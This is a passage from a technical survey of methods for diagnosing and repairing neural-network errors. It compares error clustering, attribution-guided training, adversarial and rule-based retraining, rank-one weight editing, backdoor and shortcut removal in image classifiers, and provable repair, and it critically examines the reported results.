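For the gaze classifier, HUDD found 16 clusters. Five images from each makes 80 images to examine, or 1.5% of the errors. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking at the centre, for which the classifier had no class. Retraining cannot fix that error until someone adds the class. In a classifier of head positions, two clusters shared a less obvious feature, visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

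These findings are useful even if nobody retrains the model. As *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) points out, engineers can estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how dangerous it would be, then choose a countermeasure. The retraining doesn't depend on engineers understanding the failures, since HUDD selects the same images whether or not anyone carries out step 3.

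To check the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, for which they knew settings such as the gaze angle and how far the eye was open, and listed risky values of these settings in advance. About 87% of the gaze clusters were centred near one of these values, compared with only 57% of the clusters for a classifier that detects closed eyes. The clusters therefore often correspond to plausible causes. Changing the suspected feature and checking whether the error disappeared would provide stronger evidence.

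Retraining with HUDD improved all five classifiers, by between 0.28 and 24.06 percentage points. But two baselines that used just as many newly labelled images, without HUDD's selection, did nearly as well, and HUDD beat the better one by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 81.65% to 92.73% with the better baseline and to 93.03% with HUDD. Most of the gain there came from having more suitable data, and knowing the causes of the errors added little. Even HUDD's small lead may be overstated, because it chose images that resembled errors in the test set, and the final scores appear to come from the same test set. The scores also don't show whether retraining broke any correct decisions, because they only measure the net change.

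### Searching for errors before they occur

HUDD works only on errors that testers have already seen. Defuse, a method from Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), generates new ones. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a short list of numbers (ten for handwritten digits), and the other turns such a list back into an image. A small change to the numbers produces a slightly different but still natural-looking image, such as a thinner 6.

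Defuse makes many small random changes to the lists of numbers for the training images and turns the results back into pictures. It keeps the pictures whose predicted label differs from the original's. It then groups these by their numbers, on the theory that similar errors have similar numbers. People label ten images from each group, with five people per image. If the majority label contradicts the classifier's on more than half of the ten, Defuse counts the group as a "misclassification region". Defuse can then generate as many images from that region as it needs and give them all the same label. One region contained thin 6s that a digit classifier read as 1s, and another contained 50 km/h signs that a traffic-sign classifier read as 80.

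The classifier is then fine-tuned — more precisely, Defuse minimises the loss on the original training data plus λ times the loss on the generated errors, where λ sets how strongly the errors count. Slack and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the individual errors without grouping them. All the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| | Ordinary test images, before | Ordinary test images, after Defuse | Error regions, before | Error regions, after ungrouped errors | Error regions, after Defuse |
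|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.3 | 99.1 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 96.4 |
| House numbers | 93.2 | 92.8 | 31.2 | 65.4 | 99.9 |
| German traffic signs | 98.7 | 97.7 | 27.8 | – | 85.6 |

The gap between the last two columns is the best evidence for grouping errors before training on them. However, Defuse generated its training images and the images for this test from the same regions, which favours it over the alternative. The high scores show that the fix works across each region, but not that it works on real photographs with the same problem.

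Some of the images counted as errors may not have had a clear correct label. For house numbers in the error regions, an average of 67% of annotators chose the majority label, compared with 83% for other generated images. The traffic-sign classifier's error rate on ordinary test images also rose from 1.3% to 2.3% after the repair, although Slack and colleagues concluded that Defuse did not harm performance on such images.

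### Penalising attention to the wrong region

If new images are hard to get, a developer can mark the relevant part of the existing ones and add the explanation to the loss. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several ways of doing this. They all have the form

total loss = classification loss + λ × localisation loss.

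The localisation loss depends on where the attribution falls. A person draws a box around the object, and M is 1 for each pixel inside the box and 0 for each pixel outside. One option penalises any attribution outside the box:

localisation loss = Σ (1 − M) × Â²

Here Â is the attribution of a pixel, scaled so that the largest value in the image has size 1, and the sum runs over all pixels. The factor 1 − M removes everything inside the box from the sum. A second option, which Rao and colleagues call the Energy loss, uses the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

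localisation loss = − ( Σ M × A⁺ ) ÷ ( Σ A⁺ )

A⁺ is the positive part of the attribution. If 30% of A⁺ falls on the bird and 70% on the background, this loss is −0.30. Raising the bird's share to 60% lowers the loss to −0.60. The loss does not constrain which parts of the bird the model uses. Another loss in the comparison pushes the model to spread its attribution evenly across the box, including any background inside it.

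The Waterbirds-100 dataset shows why such a penalty can help. In the training images, every land bird appears on land and every waterbird on water. The background therefore predicts the label as well as the bird does, and the classification loss alone does not favor using the bird. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background.

Rao and colleagues drew boxes on a random 1% of the training images. Averaged over four runs, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The even-spread loss raised worst-group accuracy only to 51.1%. The researchers then trained the model to identify the background instead, treating the area outside the boxes as relevant. The Energy loss again raised worst-group accuracy, from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same boxes could therefore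 steer the model towards either the bird or the background, which is strong evidence that the penalty changes what the model relies on.

The problem remains large, because 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two answers. These results also come from B-cos networks, which researchers designed so that their attributions reflect the computation accurately. Rao and colleagues warn that attribution methods for ordinary networks are often unfaithful to the model. Training against an unfaithful attribution map could improve the map without much changing how the model decides.

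On a standard set of everyday photographs, boxes on 25 images increased the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, with only a small drop in classification performance. The Energy loss worked almost as well when the boxes were 50% too large. But across these experiments, Rao and colleagues generally found a trade-off between focusing on the object and classifying correctly. The background is often a useful clue when the test images come from the same source as the training images, so a model that ignores it loses information. The penalty is therefore most useful when the developer expects the background to mislead. It also cannot detect a shortcut inside the box, such as a calibration patch that touches the lesion.

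### Attacks that a person can describe

Explanations can also guide the attacks used in adversarial retraining. The changes that PGD makes usually look like faint noise, which reveals little about why the model fails. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead searched for recognisable features that fool a classifier. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator until it produced a patch that made the classifier mistake one class for another. Patches that made it classify bees as flies tended to contain coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

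This is a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image inserted into another causes a wrong answer. It is useful as an explanation because a person can state the supposed mistake in words and then check it with new pictures. The same paper reports training networks on generated features for five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers. Half of the images in each class carried an attack, so the presence of an attack did not indicate the class. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 points for patches. The result shows that networks can learn to handle such features, but the paper does not report new attacks on the trained networks, so an attacker may still be able to find other features that fool them.

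Finding these attacks initially required someone to study the generated patches and guess which real objects might work. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search with a method called SNAFUE. It generates ten artificial patches for a chosen mistake and records how the classifier represents them in its second-to-last layer. From about 265,000 candidate images, mostly natural photographs, it picks the 300 with the most similar representations, leaving out any that already look like the target class to the classifier. It then pastes these into 50 test images and keeps the ten that work best.

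SNAFUE reproduced all nine earlier copy/paste attacks known to Casper and colleagues and found hundreds more. Adding a cat to an image of an envelope makes the classifier label the envelope a carton, and adding a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle makes it label the bicycle a tricycle. They attribute these two errors to biases in the dataset. Other errors, such as mistaking black and white birds for killer whales, seem to come from the way the network represents images.

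The method works much better between similar classes. The researchers attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes five times, each time targeting a class that the classifier already tended to confuse with it. In 963 of these 5,000 attacks, the best natural patch worked on at least half of the test images. When they tried to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 did so. They suggest using the patches for adversarial training or to guide edits to the network, but their experiments cover only diagnosis.

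### Training against broken rules

A copy/paste attack reveals an association that the classifier should not have made. A developer may also be able to state the associations that it should make. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, write these as rules such as

red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

An ordinary attack is meant to change the network's answer from "stop sign" to something else. The researchers' concept-based property attack is meant to break the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign, which a person would accept as a reason for the correct answer. It searches for a small change to the image after which the network still detects red and an octagon but no longer answers "stop sign". The researchers hope that training on the changed images will make the network rely on the right features.

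A traffic-sign classifier has no output for concepts such as "red" or "octagonal", so the method first adds these outputs. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a simple linear classifier, or probe, for each concept on the activity of an internal layer. The probes are trained on artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, including impossible ones such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, because a probe for "octagonal" trained on real signs could learn to detect the word "STOP" instead of the shape.

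To attack a rule, the algorithm needs a numerical measure of how true the rule is. Fuzzy logic provides one by allowing truth values between 0 and 1. In the version used for images, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. The rule above is equivalent to "not (red and octagonal), or stop sign". Suppose the network gives red 0.9, octagonal 0.8 and stop sign 0.95. Then "red and octagonal" is 0.8, its negation is 0.2, and the whole rule is 0.95. If an attack reduces "stop sign" to 0.1 without changing the other two values, the rule's value falls to 0.2. PGD can search for such changes with its usual steps, but it lowers the rule's truth value instead of raising the loss on the correct class.

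Rules can also expose failures that ordinary attacks would miss. Under the rule "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign", an attack succeeds if the network still correctly labels an image "stop sign" but no longer detects an octagon, which was its explanation for the label. Dankworth and colleagues prove that an ordinary attack is a special case of theirs, with no concepts in the condition. They also prove that adding concepts to the condition can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. This makes the attack more specific, but the proof doesn't show that training on it works better.

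The traffic-sign rules are limited in what they can explain because they cover only eight of the dataset's 43 classes. Six of those eight signs also involve a symbol, such as the number 50, and the probes for symbols were often poor. For networks trained on the ordinary traffic-sign data, the symbol probes had average F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.65, while the probes for shape and colour were almost perfect. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision P, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases found, as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

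### Shortcuts and attacked images

Dankworth and colleagues ran their main experiments on handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and a version of the signs with a deliberate shortcut, a small square pasted onto each image in a different colour for each class. They retrained five kinds of network on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with either PGD or the rule-breaking attack. As a check, they tried the reverse attack, which changes images to satisfy the rules better. If the content of the rules matters, the reverse attack should help less.

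On ordinary digits and signs, PGD and the rule-breaking attack gave similar F1 scores. The main exception was one network on digits, for which several rule-based training runs failed, lowering the average from 0.986 with PGD to 0.913. The results for networks that had learned the coloured-square shortcut were:

| Network | Original test images, before retraining | Original, after PGD | Original, after rule-breaking | Original, after reverse attack | PGD examples, after PGD | PGD examples, after rule-breaking |
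|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

All three kinds of retraining largely removed the shortcut where it had caused harm. The rule-breaking attack beat PGD by at most 0.020 on three networks and matched it on the other two. The reverse attack did almost as well, which suggests that most of the recovery had little to do with the rules. Dankworth and colleagues do not report a control that retrained the networks on clean images alone. If those images lacked the coloured squares, ordinary retraining might have produced most of the improvement.

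When the researchers tested the networks on rule-breaking images, those retrained on such images satisfied about as many rules as those retrained with PGD, and sometimes fewer. For example, the vision transformer trained on ordinary signs satisfied 56% of the rules after rule-based retraining and 65% after PGD. Dankworth and colleagues treat this measure with caution because a network also satisfies a rule whenever it fails to detect the concepts in the rule's condition.

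On PGD examples, PGD retraining scored higher than rule-based retraining for every network, although rule-based retraining still scored far higher than no retraining. These figures probably overstate the security of both methods. The paper does not report computing new attacks against the retrained networks, and its description suggests that the test images came from attacks on the original ones. The results on handwritten digits also suggest this, because LeNet-5 retrained with PGD scored 0.997 on both clean and attacked images, whereas the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on digits lost more than nine points of accuracy when they attacked it directly. For traffic signs, the attacker could also change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, which makes high scores under a new attack even less likely.

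The experiment therefore supports only the claim that training on broken rules helps a network handle old PGD examples it has not seen. It doesn't show whether an attacker with access to the retrained network could find new adversarial examples as easily as before, or whether PGD or rule-based retraining protects better against such an attacker.

### Detecting vulnerable code

Dankworth and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model that classifies C functions as vulnerable or safe. Their rule for memory errors labels a function vulnerable if it performs an unsafe memory operation and has at least one other warning sign, such as a missing bounds check or an unchecked allocation. The probes for the rule's five concepts were much more reliable than those for traffic-sign symbols.

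The attacks rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions, adding comments or inserting code that never runs. The standard attack kept rewrites that changed the model's answer, while the concept-based attack kept those that changed whether the rule held. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples from each. The average results over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

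| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.649 (0.008) | 0.569 (0.046) |
| After standard adversarial fine-tuning | 0.589 (0.037) | 0.423 (0.167) |
| After concept-based fine-tuning | 0.650 (0.003) | 0.587 (0.040) |

Concept-based fine-tuning clearly avoided the damage that the standard method caused. Its improvement over the original model is much less certain, because the 0.018 gain in F1 is smaller than the variation between runs and accuracy hardly changed.

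The standard method was also at a disadvantage here. Fine-tuning used only attacked examples, whereas half of the training examples in the image experiments were clean. Every example in the standard set was one where a rewrite had changed the model's answer, and training on these alone could easily disturb its other decisions. Mixing in clean code might have prevented much of the loss. All the scores in the table are for unattacked code, so they measure how well each method preserved ordinary performance, not how well it resisted further rewrites.

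## The case for editing the weights that cause an error

Even when an explanation guides retraining, the training algorithm can change any weight in the network. A developer who tested the old classifier thoroughly then has to repeat the testing, because the old results describe different weights. Supporters of weight editing think this is often unnecessary. If the cause of an error is in a small part of the network, the developer can change that part and leave the rest as tested.

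They also expect an edit to correct related errors that new training data might not. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, argue that collecting data only indirectly specifies what a model should do. A classifier that mislabels cars with wooden wheels may learn from more pictures of them, but nobody knows in advance whether it will then recognise scooters with wooden wheels. An edit that makes the network treat any wooden wheel as an ordinary wheel should correct both mistakes.

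To edit a network, the developer must locate the cause of the error and then find a change that removes it. Some researchers, such as Sotoudeh and Thakur, find the change by solving constraints. Others ask a language model to write it, calculate it from the network's activity, or search for it by trial and error.

### Locating the cause

The most direct way to test whether a unit causes an error is to switch it off and see whether the error disappears. But units work in combination, so testing them one at a time can mislead. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, take combinations into account. Suppose unit A alone adds 2 to the score of a wrong class, unit B alone adds nothing and so looks harmless, and the two together add 6. If A is added first, it adds 2 and B then adds 4. If B is added first, it adds 0 and A then adds 6. Each unit's Shapley value is its average over the two orders,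 which is 4 for A and 2 for B.

A real network has too many possible orders for an exact calculation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use an approximation that passes scores backwards through the layers once. They locate a backdoor by comparing the scores in the infected network with those in the same network before the attack, and ranking the units by the difference. An evolutionary algorithm then tries batches of random changes to the top-ranked units' weights, moving towards the changes that best remove the backdoor while preserving accuracy.

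Sun and colleagues also ran this search on randomly chosen units and on the lowest-ranked ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, editing the top-ranked units reduced the backdoor's success rate by 99%, from about 97% to below 1%, and accuracy fell by 0.6%. Editing random units reduced the success rate by 0.5%, and editing the lowest-ranked units reduced it by 0.05%. This is good evidence that an edit's location can determine whether it works. Location mattered less for reducing racial disparities in an income classifier, where editing random units removed 36% of the measured disparity, compared with 91% for the top-ranked ones.

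The backdoor experiment shows that a small group of units carried the backdoor, but it doesn't show that a developer with only the infected network could find them. A developer who still has the network from before the attack can go back to it instead of editing the infected one.

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) locate faulty units without a clean copy of the network. They record which units fire, and how strongly, on ordinary inputs and on attacked ones. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of record, and an attribution method identifies the units that this second network relies on most. The repair switches off units that fire only under attack and moves others towards their usual values. It changes the activity as each input passes through, without changing the weights. In some cases, switching off a single unit improved accuracy under attack by 20%.

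However, the units this method identifies depend on the attack used to find them. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, a repair guided by the SIT attack raised accuracy under that attack from 0.78% to 17.65% but lowered accuracy under the SPSA attack from 24.05% to 7.24%.

### Rank-one editing

The most fully developed way to calculate an edit comes from image generation. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, wanted to make changes such as turning every dome in a generator's pictures into a tree, without affecting anything else. They treated a layer as a memory that maps keys to values:

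v = Wk

The key k is the list of numbers that enters the layer at one location in the image, W is the layer's table of weights, and the value v is the list that leaves. To make the classifier treat domes as trees, the developer changes W so that the key for "dome" produces the value for "tree". The later layers then process the dome as they would a tree.

The difficulty is that the same weights store every other association too. The standard edit limits the damage with this update:

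W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the key to remap, and Λ is a column of numbers chosen so that k* now produces the desired value v*. C summarises the keys that ordinary inputs produce. If K is a table with one of these keys in each column, then C = KKᵀ. C is large in the directions that ordinary keys use most, so multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from them. The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row, and a column times a row gives a full table of changes. Mathematicians call such a table "rank one" because all its rows are multiples of a single row. In a purely linear layer, the right column is

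Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

If the layer includes a non-linear function, an algorithm searches for Λ by following gradients.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how side effects arise. Let W be the identity, so that every key initially produces itself, and let C be the identity too. The developer wants the key (0, 1) to produce (1, 0).

1. The layer currently returns (0, 1), so the output has to change by (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (1, −1).
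2. The update adds Λ times the row (0, 1) to W. The new table has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).
3. The key (0, 1) now produces (1, 0), as intended.
4. The key (1, 0) has nothing in common with (0, 1), and it still produces (1, 0).
5. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with (0, 1) by 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of the change. It now produces (1.4, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

C can reduce this damage, but only by moving it elsewhere. Suppose ordinary inputs produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The edit then protects the common key at the expense of a rare one:

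| Key | Before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the edited key | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.02, 1.02) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0) | (0.79, 0.61) |

With only two dimensions, the edit can hardly avoid affecting other keys. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, but they can also store far more associations than they have dimensions. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) finds that a linear memory can do this only if its keys overlap. The example also suggests testing an edited classifier on rare kinds of input, since C protects these least.

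A rank-one edit can change every weight in the chosen layer, not just a few, although the change to each row of weights is a multiple of the same vector. The other layers keep their weights, but later layers receive different inputs whenever an input to the edited layer overlaps with the edited key.

### Editing a classifier with one example

Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers. The developer takes an image the classifier handles well and makes a copy with one feature changed, for example by replacing a road with snow. The key is the network's activity on the copy just before the chosen layer, at the location of the snow. The value is its activity on the original image just after that layer, at the location of the road. The edit makes the network respond to snowy road as it does to ordinary road. It doesn't use the image's class label.

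In their first test, they made the edit using a single picture of a police van with snow texture in place of the road. They then collected real photographs of other vehicles on snow to test it. The edit reduced the error rate across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same example did not, whether it adjusted one layer or several. Developers would normally fine-tune on more than one image, so this baseline is easy to beat, but the result supports the claim that an edit can reduce errors in classes other than the one used to make it.

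The images most at risk from this edit were other pictures with snow, such as skiing scenes. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 246 contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images.

The second test used an attack that requires only pen and paper. CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, labelled various household objects "iPod" when they had a piece of paper with that word attached. Santurkar and colleagues edited the model so that the written word produced the same response as a blank area. Using one example, this edit corrected all the errors in their test. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of them, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it had side effects, such as making some models worse at recognising real iPods. An attacker could still write a different word, so the test doesn't show that the edited model resists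 misleading labels in general.

For a larger test, they used software to change the appearance of objects and backgrounds throughout two image datasets. They scored each fix by the net share of the resulting errors it removed. Editing consistently removed a significant share, while fine-tuning on the same examples often caused more errors than it corrected.

### Choosing the layer

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use rank-one editing to remove backdoors and shortcuts. They argue that this is easier than teaching a network to handle something new, such as snow. The network already responds correctly to the image without the trigger, so the edit only has to make it give the same response when the trigger is present.

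They support this with a proof. If the network trained on images with the trigger, the keys used to build C can include the trigger's key. C then covers that key's direction, which removes one way for an edit to cause damage. But overlap remains a problem. In the two-dimensional example, the edited key was one of the ordinary keys, and the edit still disturbed the others.

Their main addition is a way to choose the layer. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer (a type of layer that applies the same weights at every location in an image). This is not quite fair to Santurkar and colleagues, who chose the layer by testing on separate images in their large experiment. But such testing needs data, and the best layer varied with the error and the dataset. The new procedure needs as little as one pair of images:

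1. The developer supplies an image with the trigger and a clean version of the same image.
2. Software blends the first image into the second and uses gradients to work out how much each internal unit contributes to the change in the prediction.
3. For each layer, it combines these attributions with C⁻¹k*, the direction in which a rank-one edit can act. The result estimates how much an edit to that layer would help.
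4. It edits the layer with the highest score, so that the key from the triggered image produces the value from the clean one.
5. It measures the remaining difference between the two predictions and the loss of overall accuracy. It then returns to step 2, unless the difference is small enough or the accuracy loss has exceeded a set budget.

Step 3 is necessary because the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, the change in the prediction, so the total alone does not show which layer is best.

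Yang and colleagues checked the procedure's choice of layer by editing each layer separately and comparing the results. The procedure picked the best layer in four of five networks with 8 candidate layers, four of five with 16, and one of two with 12. Choosing at random would have picked the best layer much less often, but twelve networks are too few to measure the success rate precisely.

### Removing a backdoor

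For the main backdoor test, Yang and colleagues blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1% for ImageNet, and gave these images the label of the first class. The trained networks then assigned most images with the logo to that class. The table compares several fixes, with all figures in per cent:

| Fix | Cleaned images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
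|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Editing the last layer only | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Editing the chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Editing the chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

Editing with 20 cleaned images almost eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. That is a net loss of six correct decisions per 10,000 images, so the edit may have broken more than six while correcting others.

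The fine-tuning in this comparison adjusted only the last convolutional layer, at a single learning rate for these two datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network with several settings might have done considerably better. But editing the last layer with one cleaned image worked better than fine-tuning the same layer with 20, so the freedom to choose a layer does not explain the whole advantage. Each image also provides more information for an edit, because the edit matches the network's internal response to the triggered version with its response to the clean one.

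Choosing which layer to edit helped less consistently than the editing itself. With one cleaned image on ImageNet, choosing the layer reduced attack success from 3.01% to 1.61%, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with an edit to the last layer.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edit would work on variations of the trigger. They trained one network on logos of four strengths and another on logos in five positions, then edited each network using one image. Attack success was 5.17% at the strength used for the edit and at most 7.91% at the others. It was 6.36% at the position used for the edit and at most 9.47% in the other positions they report. This suggests that the edit works on more than one exact pattern of pixels, although each network had been trained on every variation it was tested on.

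None of these tests used an adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their study, arguing that attackers often lack the full access to the model that such examples require. They also report no search for new triggers against the edited network. The known logo had largely stopped working, but an attacker who studied the new weights might find another pattern with the same effect. Sun and colleagues included adversarial examples and cut attack success on CIFAR-10 by 95%. But they made the examples before the repair with a single-step attack, then used some for the repair and the rest for the test, so the result covers only attacks made against the original network.

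### Shortcuts and the skin-lesion test

Another way to remove an unwanted feature, or artefact, is to find the direction that represents it in the network's activity. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which has two main versions. The projective version, P-ClArC, suppresses the artefact's direction for every input. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to inputs during fine-tuning so that its presence no longer predicts the class.

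Suppressing an artefact's direction has the same weakness as a rank-one edit. It also removes the part of a useful feature that lies along that direction. If the artefact points along (0, 1), for example, a useful feature of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0).

Yang and colleagues compared both versions with editing. They added the logo to half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class without changing the labels, so that the logo became a shortcut to the correct answer. They also trained a classifier on skin-lesion images with the coloured-patch shortcut. To make clean versions of these images, they covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The figures are accuracies in per cent on the class that carried the artefact:

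| Fix | CIFAR-10, without logo | CIFAR-10, with logo | Skin lesions, without patch | Skin lesions, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.42 | 100.00 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 images | 88.97 | 99.62 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| P-ClArC, 20 images | 16.89 | 17.12 | – | – |
| A-ClArC, 20 images | 76.77 | 79.34 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Editing, 20 images (10 for skin lesions) | 94.30 | 94.42 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

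If a classifier no longer uses the artefact, it should be equally accurate on images with and without it. P-ClArC made the two accuracies almost equal on CIFAR-10, but only because it made the classifier fail on most images of the affected class. Accuracy over all ten classes was still 88.29%, which largely hid this failure. Editing closed the gap between the two accuracies while preserving accuracy on the affected class.

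On skin lesions, editing reduced the accuracy advantage of images with patches from 26 points to 1.5. The edit clearly reduced the classifier's reliance on patches, but how much remains is uncertain. The recorded accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 images in each group, so a gap of 1.5 points would be only three images. The edited classifier still got 39% of the benign lesions without patches wrong, so reducing its reliance on patches did not teach it to recognise these lesions reliably.

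Nauta and colleagues pasted patches beside malignant lesions. Yang and colleagues do not report doing this, and their figures appear to cover only benign lesions, so it is unclear how many cancers beside a patch the edited classifier would miss.

An independent comparison supports explanation-based fixes in general more than it supports editing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five ways to correct shortcuts in image classifiers when data were scarce and the shortcut was very strong. The five included P-ClArC but not rank-one editing. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a form of retraining that makes small changes to images to flip the classifier's decision and adds the changed images to the training data.

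Delzer and Bender also found that many methods depend on labels showing which images contain the artefact. People often cannot label the images by hand, and an automated tool that groups images by their heatmaps worked poorly when the feature was complex or the exceptions were rare. Editing needs far fewer examples, but someone still has to recognise the artefact and produce a clean version of at least one image.

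### Editing sparse features

The methods above start from an artefact someone has already noticed. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features to edit. This is a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any input. Researchers then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

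Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses such features to make permanent changes to a classifier's last layer. To suppress a feature, the method changes each weight w to

w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|).

Here c is the feature's contribution to the unit that the weight comes from, and α sets the strength of the edit. For example, if w is 0.5 and c is 0.4, an α of 2 reduces the weight to 0.1, and an α of 3 reduces it to zero. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

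In a ten-class classifier, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. A rank-one edit did about as well. These results show precise control over the network, but disabling a class is easier than fixing its errors while keeping its correct answers.

Another feature was active for tower-like shapes, including church towers and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the classifier could also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the tower feature had counted as evidence against that class. A developer who suppressed "tower" to correct an error about churches would therefore have changed decisions about two unrelated objects. In a classifier with 100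 classes, Flovik found that classes shared more features and that the side effects were larger, though still limited. Flovik leaves the link between such features and adversarial weaknesses to future research.

A feature can also match something recognisable in the image without controlling the decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a classifier that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Eight hand-picked features corresponded roughly to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. Blurring the area around these patches changed 22% of the predictions, compared with 4.5% for randomly chosen areas, so the features did point to parts of the images that affected the predictions.

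Suppressing the features themselves had almost no effect. Even when Sharma removed a feature from every location in the image, the score of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average, and no predictions changed. The classifier probably relies on several features to recognize an aircraft, so the remaining ones are enough to support the same answer.

The two studies also suppress features differently. Sharma removes only the chosen feature's contribution, while Flovik's formula weakens everything that passes through the same units, including contributions from other features. This difference, along with the smaller number of classes and the adjustable strength, may partly explain why Flovik's edits had much stronger effects. Sharma suggests suppressing groups of related features together. This could make an edit strong enough to change a decision, but each added feature is one that other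 classes may also need.

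## The case for repairs with mathematical guarantees

Retraining can leave some known errors in place, and an edit based on a correct explanation can miss some cases. Supporters of provable repair consider this inadequate when a single error could, for example, turn one aircraft towards another. They want the developer to state what the network must do on certain inputs, then compute a change that is mathematically guaranteed to produce that behavior. Unlike a failed training run, a provable method can sometimes show that no change to the chosen layer would meet the requirement.

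### Why a single layer is hard to change

Each ReLU unit is on for a given input if its sum is positive, and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides the input space into many regions, each with its own linear formula.

Changing a weight can alter the formula inside a region and move the region's boundaries. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example with three hidden units, in which doubling one weight moves a boundary from 1 to 0.5, so an input between those values falls under a different formula. To find a repair, a solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations of units being on or off. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An earlier method that tackled it directly had repaired only three inputs of a small aircraft network after running for days.

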